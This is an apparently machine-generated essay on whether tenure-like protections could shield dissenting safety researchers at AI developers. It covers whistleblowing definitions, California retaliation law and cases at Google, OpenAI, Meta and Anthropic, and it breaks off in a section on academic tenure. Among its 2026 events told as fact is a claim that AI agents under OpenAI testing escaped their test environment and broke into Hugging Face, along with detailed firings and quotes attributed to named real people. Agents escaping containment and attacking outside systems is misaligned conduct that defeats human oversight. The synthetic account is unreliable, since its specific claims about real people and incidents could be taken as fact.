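# Protecting Dissenting Safety Researchers Inside AI Developers: What Academic Tenure Can and Cannot Teach

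## Internal dissent, retaliation and employment at will

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ safety researchers to find, measure or reduce the dangers of their own models. Some test whether a new model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Others study whether a model deceives its users, or build monitoring to detect deception. Their findings can delay a release and cost the company money, and in the United States the company can usually dismiss them without giving a reason. Universities faced a similar problem with their own researchers and settled on tenure, an appointment with no end date that the university can end only for specified causes and after a hearing. Whether tenure or something like it would work inside an AI developer is an open question.

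The question matters because safety researchers work on models before release and often know things that nobody outside the company knows yet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of what outsiders learn about a developer's practices comes from the developer itself. It cites a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about their models' risks and 31% for openness about their efforts to reduce those risks, though the scores may have changed since. Outside evaluators sometimes test a model before release, but the developer decides how much time and access they get.

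Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms. That is plausible for a widely used product, but it cannot be true of a model that only the company's staff have run.

### Five acts that are easy to confuse

Ines is a hypothetical safety researcher at an AI developer. The company's written safety policy requires two weeks of testing before any release to determine whether a new model can assist in cyberattacks.

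Dissent is open disagreement with an employer's decision or practice, and it is internal when it stays inside the company. Ines tells the head of research that two weeks is too short for a model this capable and that the policy should require six. She thinks the policy is a mistake, but she isn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, in the hope that it will stop. Ines would be a whistleblower if she discovered that managers had recorded the two-week test as complete after three days and told a member of the board. The standard academic definition comes from *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), which limits the term to "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" that current or former members of an organisation disclose to people who may be able to do something about them. It treats merely suggesting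 improvements to a legitimate practice as another form of dissidence. *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors* (Hersh, 2001) also includes activities that the discloser believes to be dangerous. The difference matters for safety researchers because a legitimate decision to test for two weeks may still be dangerous. Ines's complaint about that policy falls outside Near and Miceli's definition but arguably inside Hersh's.

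Scholars also disagree about whether a complaint must go outside the organization to count as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli found that some earlier writers counted only disclosures to outsiders, while others counted any complaint made to someone other than the immediate supervisor. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* uses "whistleblowing" only for reports to the press and government agencies, and calls other reports "internal reporting." The broader definition suits AI developers better, because a board can stop a release just as a regulator can.

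Leaking is passing confidential information out of the company without permission, whatever the purpose. Ines leaks when she sends the test logs to a journalist from a private account. She may also be whistleblowing, if publicity could stop the release. An employee who tells a friend at a hedge fund the launch date is leaking but not whistleblowing. The two overlap often enough that some definitions nearly merge them. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes one that describes whistleblowing as the release of non-public information, as a moral protest, outside normal channels. Christopher Wylie both leaked and blew the whistle when he revealed in 2018 how Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) counts him as one of the few technology whistleblowers, and one of the first, to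 risk liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement.

Refusal means declining a task while staying in the job. Ines's manager asks her to sign the form certifying that the test is complete, and she declines. She does not have to tell anyone else.

Resigning in protest means leaving because of a disagreement and making the reason known. Ines quits and publishes a letter explaining, without revealing confidential details, that she no longer trusts the company's testing. If she had left quietly, nobody could have known whether she was protesting or moving to a better-paid job.

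Near and Miceli note that some people, such as internal auditors, have an official duty to report wrongdoing but may come under unofficial pressure to keep quiet. Safety researchers are in much the same position. A safety researcher who writes that a new model is dangerous may just be doing their job, whereas a sales manager who wrote the same thing would be dissenting. It would be awkward for the company to punish the researcher openly for doing that job, so a manager who wants to do so has an incentive to find another reason.

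The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, offers a way to classify these acts. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, describes exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication. Internal dissent is the plainest form of voice, and Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice too. An anonymous leak is a weaker form because the speaker cannot answer questions or correct a misreading. Refusal falls between exit and voice, since Ines stays in the company but withdraws from one piece of its work. Resignation is exit, and the published letter adds voice, which fits the theory because Hirschman did not treat the two as mutually exclusive.

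A company learns more from a researcher who speaks up than from one who quits, because quitting mostly shows only that something is wrong and removes the person who knew what it was. Managers may not mind that loss. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may have an interest in offering some way out to people "whose voice might be uncomfortable". At AI developers, much of a researcher's pay can take the form of unvested equity, company shares that the researcher loses if the job ends before a set date. This makes quitting expensive without making it any safer to speak, so a researcher in that position may well do neither.

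### What at-will employment permits

Many of the leading AI developers are in California, where employment is at will by default. Under section 2922 of the state's Labor Code, as reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), either side may end a job that has no specified term by giving the other notice. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that either party may end an at-will job "for any or no reason", and that the duty of good faith implied in every contract does not bar an employer from dismissing someone arbitrarily, for example by ignoring its own personnel policies. So a developer may dismiss a safety researcher because a manager is tired of hearing objections, and ignoring the staff handbook does not make the dismissal unlawful unless the handbook has become part of the contract.

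BAM Law's *Employment At Will in California* (2010) lists three grounds on which an employer may end a fixed-term job early: wilful breach of duty, habitual neglect of duty, or continued incapacity to do the work. This is a simple form of for-cause protection, which lets an employer remove someone only for listed reasons that it must prove. California law therefore already allows such protection, since at-will employment is a default that the parties can contract out of.

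ALFA International's *Labor & Employment* sets out the main exceptions to at-will employment. A court may find that the employer's conduct amounted to an unwritten agreement to dismiss only for good cause. Employers can largely prevent such a finding, and ALFA International advises them to do so with a strong at-will statement in the handbook. State and federal law also forbids dismissal on discriminatory grounds such as race or sex, but this helps a dissenting researcher only if discrimination was part of the reason for the dismissal. ALFA International also lists the implied duty of good faith, but after *Guz* that duty adds very little protection for at-will employees.

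The most promising exception for a researcher is dismissal in violation of fundamental public policy. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) collects examples. One employee could sue after losing a job for refusing to enter an inpatient alcohol programme; another lost a job after a lawyer wrote to the employer asking for better hours and parental leave. Both claims rested on a specific provision of the state constitution or a statute. Ines's view that the company should test for six weeks has no such legal basis, and even her discovery about the falsified test might not have had one. Bommasani and colleagues found that, as of June 2025, many whistleblower protections centred on violations of law, whereas releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might break no law. Whistleblower statutes add further exceptions, which vary with what the employee reported and to whom.

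### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Retaliation is any harm that an employer does to an employee because the employee spoke up. The motive is hard to establish because only the employer knows it directly. The employee has to infer it from the timing, from what managers wrote to one another, or from how the company treated other people who did the same thing, and the company holds most of that evidence.

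Even when employment is at will, employers in practice want a reason ready for firing someone. CalChamber's *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* warns them that at-will status alone is little defence against a retaliation claim. The dispute then moves to whether the stated reason is the real one or a pretext that hides it.

In the leading California case, Wallen Lawson, an employee of the paint manufacturer PPG, claimed to have uncovered a supervisor's scheme to mis-tint unpopular colours so that the company could avoid buying them back (Proskauer, *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, 2022). Lawson refused to take part and made two anonymous complaints to the ethics hotline (Weisenfeld, *California Supreme Court Eases Path for Whistleblowing Employees*, 2022). PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but it also dismissed Lawson for poor performance.

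A federal trial court applied a three-step test to Lawson's claim, as Kruger describes in the state Supreme Court's opinion in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* The employee first makes out a basic case of retaliation. The employer then states a legitimate reason for what it did, and the employee must show that the reason is a pretext. Lawson made out a basic case and PPG offered evidence of poor performance, but Lawson did not show that this reason was a pretext, so he lost.

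The test has an obvious weakness, which is that a stated reason can be true and still not be the whole reason. Suppose that Ines, after months of objections, copies a test log to her own laptop so that she can work on it at home, and that a company rule forbids this. The company dismisses her for it. Perhaps it would have dismissed anybody. Perhaps anybody else would have got a warning, or perhaps managers found the file only because they went looking after her last complaint. The breach is real in every version, and the paperwork might look identical. Lawyers call a decision with both a lawful and an unlawful reason behind it a mixed-motive case. (OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, for alleged breaches of its rules on sensitive information, led to a dispute of this general kind.)

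In 2022 the California Supreme Court replaced the three steps with a test that takes mixed motives into account for claims under the state's whistleblower statute. *California statute, not SCOTUS case, provides standard for whistleblower retaliation suits* (2022), a post on the legal blog At the Lectern, quotes the holding. The employee must show that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor. The employer must then prove, by the more demanding "clear and convincing evidence" standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees considerably, since Ines could admit to copying the file and still win. But she would first have to qualify as a whistleblower under the statute, and she would still need enough evidence of motive to meet her own burden of proof. The new test does not help a researcher who only argued that a policy was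 unwise.

Any protection strong enough to stop a pretextual dismissal will sometimes also delay a deserved one. Even an honest company cannot easily prove that it lacked a retaliatory motive, and an employee who expects a bad review has some reason to file a complaint first. Near and Miceli also acknowledge that managers may act against a whistleblower because they sincerely think the charge is frivolous.

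### Retaliation without dismissal

An employer can do a lot of damage without firing anyone. Near and Miceli mention a Defense Department auditor who reported overcharging by an aircraft-parts contractor and then, by the auditor's account, was transferred involuntarily. At an AI developer, safety experiments on large models need a great deal of computing time, and a manager who cuts a researcher's share of it can end a line of work without touching the researcher's salary. A manager can even more easily exclude the researcher from meetings, so that they hear of a release too late to object. The company can also block publication of a paper, which keeps the finding from outsiders and weakens the researcher's chances of a job elsewhere. Or it can close the whole team and scatter its members, in which case there may be no one who can say the decision was aimed at them.

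Each of these has an innocent explanation that is often true. Computing time is scarce, papers can give away trade secrets, and companies reorganise constantly. California's contributing-factor test covers demotion and "other adverse action" as well as dismissal, but a cut in computing budget is much harder to challenge in court than a dismissal.

### Three protections and what each would change

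With tenure, Ines's employer would have to name a cause from an agreed list and prove it at a hearing before dismissing her. At present, she loses her job first and then has to prove the employer's motive. Tenure would not by itself give her back her computing time.

An independent reporting line gives the researcher a right and a duty to report to the board or an outside body without going through the managers concerned. Some old evidence suggests that potential whistleblowers care more about whether their report will have an effect than about safety from reprisal. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, with roughly 7,800 respondents in 15 federal departments and agencies. About 80% ranked the prospect of their report having an effect among their two most important considerations, while about 40% ranked protection from retaliation that highly. But civil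 servants already had far more job security than at-will employees do, so they had less reason to put retaliation first.

A contractual guarantee changes the consequences of dismissal. The company could still dismiss Ines whenever it liked, but it might have to let her keep her unvested equity, or waive any non-disparagement clause, in which departing employees often promise not to criticise the company. She would lose her job but keep her savings, and she would be free to say why she thought she had been dismissed.

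## What happened to dissenting researchers at AI developers

Between 2020 and 2026, Google and OpenAI ended the employment of at least eight people who had objected to something their employer was doing, although Google says one of them resigned. Not all eight were safety researchers in the strict sense, and the companies never gave the objection itself as the reason. Other researchers kept their jobs but say they lost computing time or could not publish. Hundreds of employees have criticised their employers' race to build more capable models and faced no known penalty.

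### Three departures from Google

Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from training text. A Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. She replied with conditions, including that Google disclose who had reviewed the paper and what they had objected to, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if the conditions were not met. She also emailed an internal group for women in AI research, complaining of her treatment and telling colleagues that their work on diversity was achieving nothing. Google replied that it accepted her resignation and was making it effective immediately because parts of that email were inconsistent with what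 it expected of a manager.

Gebru and Google largely agree on who wrote what to whom. Gebru says she had offered to negotiate a departure date, not to leave that day, so she considers her departure a firing. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and that its authors had submitted it a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Colleagues replied that reviewers routinely approved papers at shorter notice. Their reply matters more than the dispute over whether she resigned, because uneven enforcement of a rule is one of the few signs of pretext that people outside management can check.

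Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the team and co-wrote the paper, openly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her work account, and in February it dismissed her, saying she had breached its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, Mitchell had been using a script to search her own messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. If so, the alleged breach was also part of her dissent. Google has an obvious interest in stopping employees from copying files in bulk, but so does an employee who expects to have to prove retaliation in collecting evidence before losing access to it. Google did not publish its findings, so outsiders cannot tell what Mitchell copied or whether Google had dismissed anyone else for the same thing.

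Satrajit Chatterjee disagreed with colleagues at Google over a scientific result. In 2021 a group of Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their machine-learning system could lay out the components of a computer chip in hours, with results at least as good as those of human engineers. Chatterjee led a team that compared the system with other methods and wrote a rebuttal. Google refused to let them publish it and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. The company said that it had dismissed him "with cause", that it stood by the original paper, and that the rebuttal had not met its standards. Chatterjee sued, alleging that Google had punished him for objecting to results he considered misleading. The researchers who led the original work said that he had spent years spreading misinformation about it.

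*Nature* later reviewed the paper and let it stand with an addendum, though some outside chip designers still dispute its claims. So Chatterjee may well have been wrong on the science. Any protection for dissent has to cover people who turn out to be wrong, because nobody knows which ones they are when they first object. It also has to leave the company a way to end a dispute that has become harassment, if that is what happened here.

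### Two earlier cases at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. In April 2024 the reporters Woo and Palazzolo reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Their account relied on one person with knowledge of the situation, and it was unclear what information was involved. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation. OpenAI may also have had a motive unrelated to safety. Woo and Palazzolo noted that Aschenbrenner was an ally of chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

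Aschenbrenner gave his own account that June, which the blogger thezvi presented in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's defences against theft by foreign states were inadequate, shared it with members of the board after a security incident, and then received a warning from human resources. He said the alleged leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said that such sharing was normal at the company, and that OpenAI told him the memo to the board was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised, including to the board, did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

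Nobody disputes that Aschenbrenner sent a document to outsiders. It is unclear whether the document was still confidential after his edits, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed a researcher who did the same but had never written to the board. The public knows almost nothing about Izmailov's side of the story.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She called the accusation "absolutely false" (KFGO, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*).

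Sayidali and colleagues, who are arguing for a new whistleblower law, treat the case as part of a pattern but acknowledge that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders also cannot rule out that the company was right. Discrimination complaints are usually kept confidential to protect the person who complained, so an employer may have no decent way to show that its case is sound. Employers can also rely on this confidentiality to avoid scrutiny of a weak case.

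### The dismissals of October 2026

The best-documented dispute began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, published a detailed report in late August.

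Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact inside OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Both studied chain-of-thought monitorability, or whether people can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

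All three criticised the AI industry in public that September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) collects some of their posts. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. Wang warned that speeding towards AI that improves itself was dangerous. Korbak wrote of being unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so. On 12 September, Altman called giving independent evaluators employee-like access "a great idea".

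On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired the three. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the first public allegation from the *Journal*, that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI was vaguer in its own statement that day, saying that an investigation had confirmed that three individuals "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

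A week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. OpenAI answered on X the next morning. It had sent its staff a memo on the subject the day before the letter appeared. The two sides' accounts can be compared on six points.

On 1 September *The Information* had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the worries it raised about monitoring. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the article's source and say they do not know who was. They add that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such models. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of this leak, so they are responding to a rumour among staff, and their denial may have no bearing on the actual grounds.

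**Contact with METR.** Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI's statements on this are hard to reconcile. The Straits Times reported on 2 October that, according to OpenAI, the violations included work involving an outside evaluator. A week later, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to communication with METR. But *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) paraphrases OpenAI as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" the work with an outside evaluation group. The natural reading is that contact with an evaluator was part of the complaint and that OpenAI says there was more.

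**Contact with other companies.** Balesni was trying to broker commitments among AI developers to keep their models monitorable. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denies ever sharing any. The three write that Balesni discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Aschenbrenner's defence two years earlier was similar. The three thus confirm that Balesni sent company materials to outsiders, but they do not say whether the people he checked in with had approved each document or only the project. OpenAI has not said publicly which materials it objects to.

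**The executive's email.** Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The three researchers say OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. They say her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI has not publicly responded to this account. Its records should contain her request to IT and her report to the executive, so the company could settle much of the question.

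OpenAI said that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and in the statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) it called its investigation thorough. Korbak and colleagues say that nobody had run an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack before, and that the company was writing the rules for that investigation as it went along. Both accounts could be true, because a general ban on sending out confidential material may have been clear even if nobody had decided what METR's investigators were entitled to see. The wording of the policies in force that summer would help to settle this, but neither side has published it.

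OpenAI said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company told NPR that each researcher had broken the rules more than once. Korbak and colleagues mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo. They believe the rumour rests on a mistaken assumption, and they say OpenAI never raised it with them. If the memo was part of the case against them, they had no chance to answer it.

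The accounts contradict each other on motive. Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, and called the stated grounds a pretext. OpenAI said the decisions were not about raising safety concerns and that it does not dismiss people for doing so. It also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

The two sides hardly disagree about what should happen next. The letter recommends that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the monitorability of its most capable models, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, with clear rules for such contact. An unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed in the staff memo, and OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. This agreement is only weak evidence about why OpenAI fired the three, because an employer would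 endorse those recommendations whether it was acting in good faith or wanted to end the dispute.

Some of the known facts favour each side. OpenAI tolerated the September posts for several weeks, which suggests that public criticism alone did not prompt the dismissals. But OpenAI dismissed the three together, even though the reasons they say they received concern quite different conduct. A single investigation might explain this innocently, since a company that searches many accounts for the source of a press leak can find unrelated breaches. But if the company searched mainly the accounts of outspoken researchers, it would find breaches mainly among them.

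Koch and two co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers or have worked at an AI developer, are more critical of OpenAI. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), they argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The timing is awkward because two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Still, a company can consistently give evaluators access under an agreement and forbid individual employees to decide for themselves what to send. It remains in dispute whether OpenAI had set such a rule in advance and whether the three people it fired broke it.

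Outsiders cannot verify what the three researchers sent to METR or anyone else, what their managers had approved, what the investigation found, or whether OpenAI had let other employees off with a warning for similar conduct. METR could describe its own exchanges with Korbak, but it declined to comment to NPR. The three researchers are interested parties and may be bound by confidentiality themselves. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

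Even if OpenAI was right about all three, the way it dismissed them may have done harm. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. A colleague who heard only that would not know what to stop doing, and the cautious response would be to talk less to outside evaluators altogether. The three say this is already happening and that former colleagues are afraid to speak. OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether they are right. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers.

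### Withheld computing time and blocked research

OpenAI launched Aschenbrenner's old team, Superalignment, in July 2023 under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The promise was weaker than it sounded. The amount was fixed while OpenAI's total computing power was growing fast, so even full delivery would have given the team a shrinking share. OpenAI also published no schedule, so it could have delivered very little in the first year without clearly breaking its promise.

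Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, soon after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, and Fortune (2024) asked whether OpenAI was gradually hollowing out its safety team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, 2024). Several people familiar with the team told the press that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to the promised share. OpenAI closed the team and said that it would spread the work across other groups. In reply to Leike, Altman agreed that there was a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

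Nobody has shown that OpenAI withheld the computing power to punish anyone, though the effect on the research was the same whatever the motive. Chips were scarce throughout the industry, and managers who simply gave products priority would have made the same choice.

Limits on publication are just as hard to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned that October, partly to publish more freely. He wrote that some constraints on publication are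 reasonable in industry but that OpenAI's had become too much for the topics he wanted to cover.

The most specific allegations of suppressed research come from Meta, though they concern virtual reality rather than AI models. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children on its virtual-reality platforms. They were among six current and former employees who had given documents to Congress. The six alleged that after earlier leaks Meta's lawyers began screening and sometimes vetoing research on sensitive subjects, and advised researchers how to avoid creating damaging records. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. According to Sattizahn, a manager ordered the team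 to delete the recording and the written record of the claim.

Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from selected documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since early 2022, and that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. The number of studies does not refute the charge, since a company could approve 180 harmless studies and block the few that mattered. The privacy argument is stronger because the law could explain the deletion of a recording, but it is less obvious that the law would require the team to delete its own note of what the teenager had alleged.

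The Meta researchers had documents, an advantage most of the people in this section lacked. A researcher whose manager rejects a study before it starts may have no documents to give the Senate.

### Critics who kept their jobs

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signers and credit Wang with coining the term "pacing". No report has emerged of OpenAI punishing employees for signing. Wang lost her job about two months later, but by her account the stated reason concerned the email, not the open letter.

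This is evidence of tolerance, but signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is about the safest form of dissent. A company cannot dismiss 394 employees without badly hurting itself, and the signers asked the whole industry to slow down, so they did not have to accuse their own employer of anything. A lone researcher who tells a manager that next week's release is unsafe has neither advantage.

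A second example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and caring more about beating each other than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Fortune reports that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement, while *'Gambling with our lives'* by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) mentions one senior colleague who did so.

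The colleagues' position is better evidence about the company than Coxon's. Coxon had resigned, so Anthropic could no longer dismiss him. The same was true of the researchers in the wave of "loud quitting" that Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) described that February. Anyone who agreed with him and stayed at the company was taking a risk. There are no public reports that Anthropic disciplined them, or of how they have fared since. They may have suffered nothing, or they may have lost influence in ways that journalists would not notice. Korbak's case is a reason not to conclude too much from the first few weeks. On 11 September he was publicly grateful that OpenAI let him criticise it, and by 1 October he was out of a job, for reasons that may or may not have been connected to his criticism.

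### The known cases and the missing ones

| Case | Form of dissent | Employer's response | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Resisting an order to withdraw a paper; critical email to colleagues | Immediate end of employment | Gebru had resigned, and her email was inconsistent with a manager's role |
| Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Open criticism of Gebru's treatment | Dismissal | Moving confidential documents and private data out of the company |
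| Satrajit Chatterjee, Google, 2022 | Rebuttal of a published Google paper | Refusal to publish; dismissal | Dismissal "with cause"; rebuttal below Google's standards |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Memo on weak security, shared with board members | Warning, by his account; dismissal | Alleged leaking |
| Safety executive, OpenAI, January 2026 | Internal objection to AI erotica on ChatGPT | Dismissal | Sex discrimination, which she denies |
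| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, October 2026 | Public criticism; all three say that raising concerns or working with outsiders cost them their jobs | Dismissal | Mishandling sensitive information |
| Superalignment team, OpenAI, 2023–24 | Requests for promised computing power; Leike's public criticism on leaving | Reported refusals; closure of the team after its leaders left | Safety work to continue in other groups |
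| Virtual-reality researchers, Meta, disclosed in 2025 | Research on harm to children; later disclosure to Congress | Alleged vetoes and deletion of findings | Meta denies suppression and cites privacy law |
| *Pacing the Frontier* signers, OpenAI, 2026 | Petition for slower development | No known penalty | None |
| Colleagues who agreed with Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Public agreement with a resignation statement | No known penalty | None |

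These cases are not a fair sample. A dismissal becomes public only if somebody talks about it, and that person usually needs savings, good prospects of another job, and freedom from any agreement not to criticise the company. Researchers who lose their computing time but keep their salary have less reason to go to a journalist than those who are dismissed. Successful objections also tend to go unreported. When a manager delays a release by a month in response to an objection, the researcher has no grievance to publish, and the company may not want to advertise that the model was unsafe.

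A table of public cases is a poor guide to how safe dissent is at each developer. Suppose that two developers each employ a hundred safety researchers, all of whom object to something during a year. The first takes most of the objections seriously but fires two researchers, who publish angry letters. The second fires nobody but quietly cuts the computing time of thirty. Only the first would appear in the table, although most researchers would be safer objecting there. OpenAI's prominence above may therefore reflect harsher treatment of dissenters, a staff unusually willing to speak in public, or both. The absence of a case from Google DeepMind since Google Brain and DeepMind merged in 2023 is not evidence that dissent is safe there.

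## What academic tenure guarantees

The companies in these cases decided for themselves whether they had good grounds for dismissal and published little of what they found. A US university must normally state its grounds in writing and prove them at a hearing before it can dismiss a tenured professor.

Many universities borrow their rules from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a professional body that first met in 1915. That year, a committee of fifteen professors received eleven complaints, most of them about dismissals. All five cases the AAUP had recently investigated concerned, at least partly, a professor's right to speak or take part in politics outside the university. In the AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*, the committee compared professors to federal judges, whom the president appoints but cannot overrule. It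 argued that trustees could appoint professors but had no right to control their conclusions.

The committee's argument for academic freedom applied to universities, not private companies. It held that most universities are a public trust because they ask the public for money and moral support, and it criticised trustees who behaved like private employers. It took no position on schools that donors set up to promote a doctrine, except that they should not pretend to be impartial. On this reasoning, an AI developer, as a private business, does not owe its researchers academic freedom by default. But a developer that cites its safety research when asking the public to trust its models is making much the same kind of appeal as a university.

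### The parts of tenure

The American Association of University Professors and the Association of American Colleges, which represented the institutions, agreed on the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*. Because the statement is not law, it gains legal force mainly when a university writes it into its contracts or rules.

Probation before tenure may last at most seven years, including full-time service at other universities. An academic who has already served more than three years elsewhere may agree in writing to up to four more years of probation. The university must decide at least twelve months before probation ends, so anyone it turns down has a year to look for work. The cap stops a university from keeping people on probation for their whole careers, but seven years would be far too long at an AI developer, given that OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less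 than one year.

After probation, the university may dismiss a professor only for "adequate cause". The AAUP has never defined this phrase very precisely. In 1915 it left each university to define its own grounds "with reasonable definiteness", and the 1940 text doesn't list any. Texas's guidelines for its public colleges in the 1960s named professional incompetence, moral turpitude and gross neglect of professional responsibilities. Any such list allows far fewer grounds for dismissal than the at-will rule, though a determined employer can interpret "neglect" broadly.

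A university may also end tenured appointments in a financial exigency, which the 1940 text treats as an extraordinary circumstance and requires to be "demonstrably bona fide". The text makes no similar exception for ordinary reorganisation. A company would have to define exigency carefully, since a growing firm can deliberately lose money for years.

### A dismissal step by step

The rest of tenure is procedural. Marquette University has a fairly typical procedure, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court described in *John McAdams v. Marquette University* (2018). Suppose Ines, the hypothetical researcher who copied a test log to her own laptop, is a tenured professor there, and the university wants to dismiss her for it.

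Before Marquette can dismiss a tenured professor, it must send her a notice that names the rule she allegedly broke, the date and place, the facts and the witnesses against her. She would normally keep working during the proceedings. Under a 1958 statement approved by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Association of American Colleges, a university should suspend a professor during that time only if her presence threatens immediate harm to herself or others, and almost always with pay.

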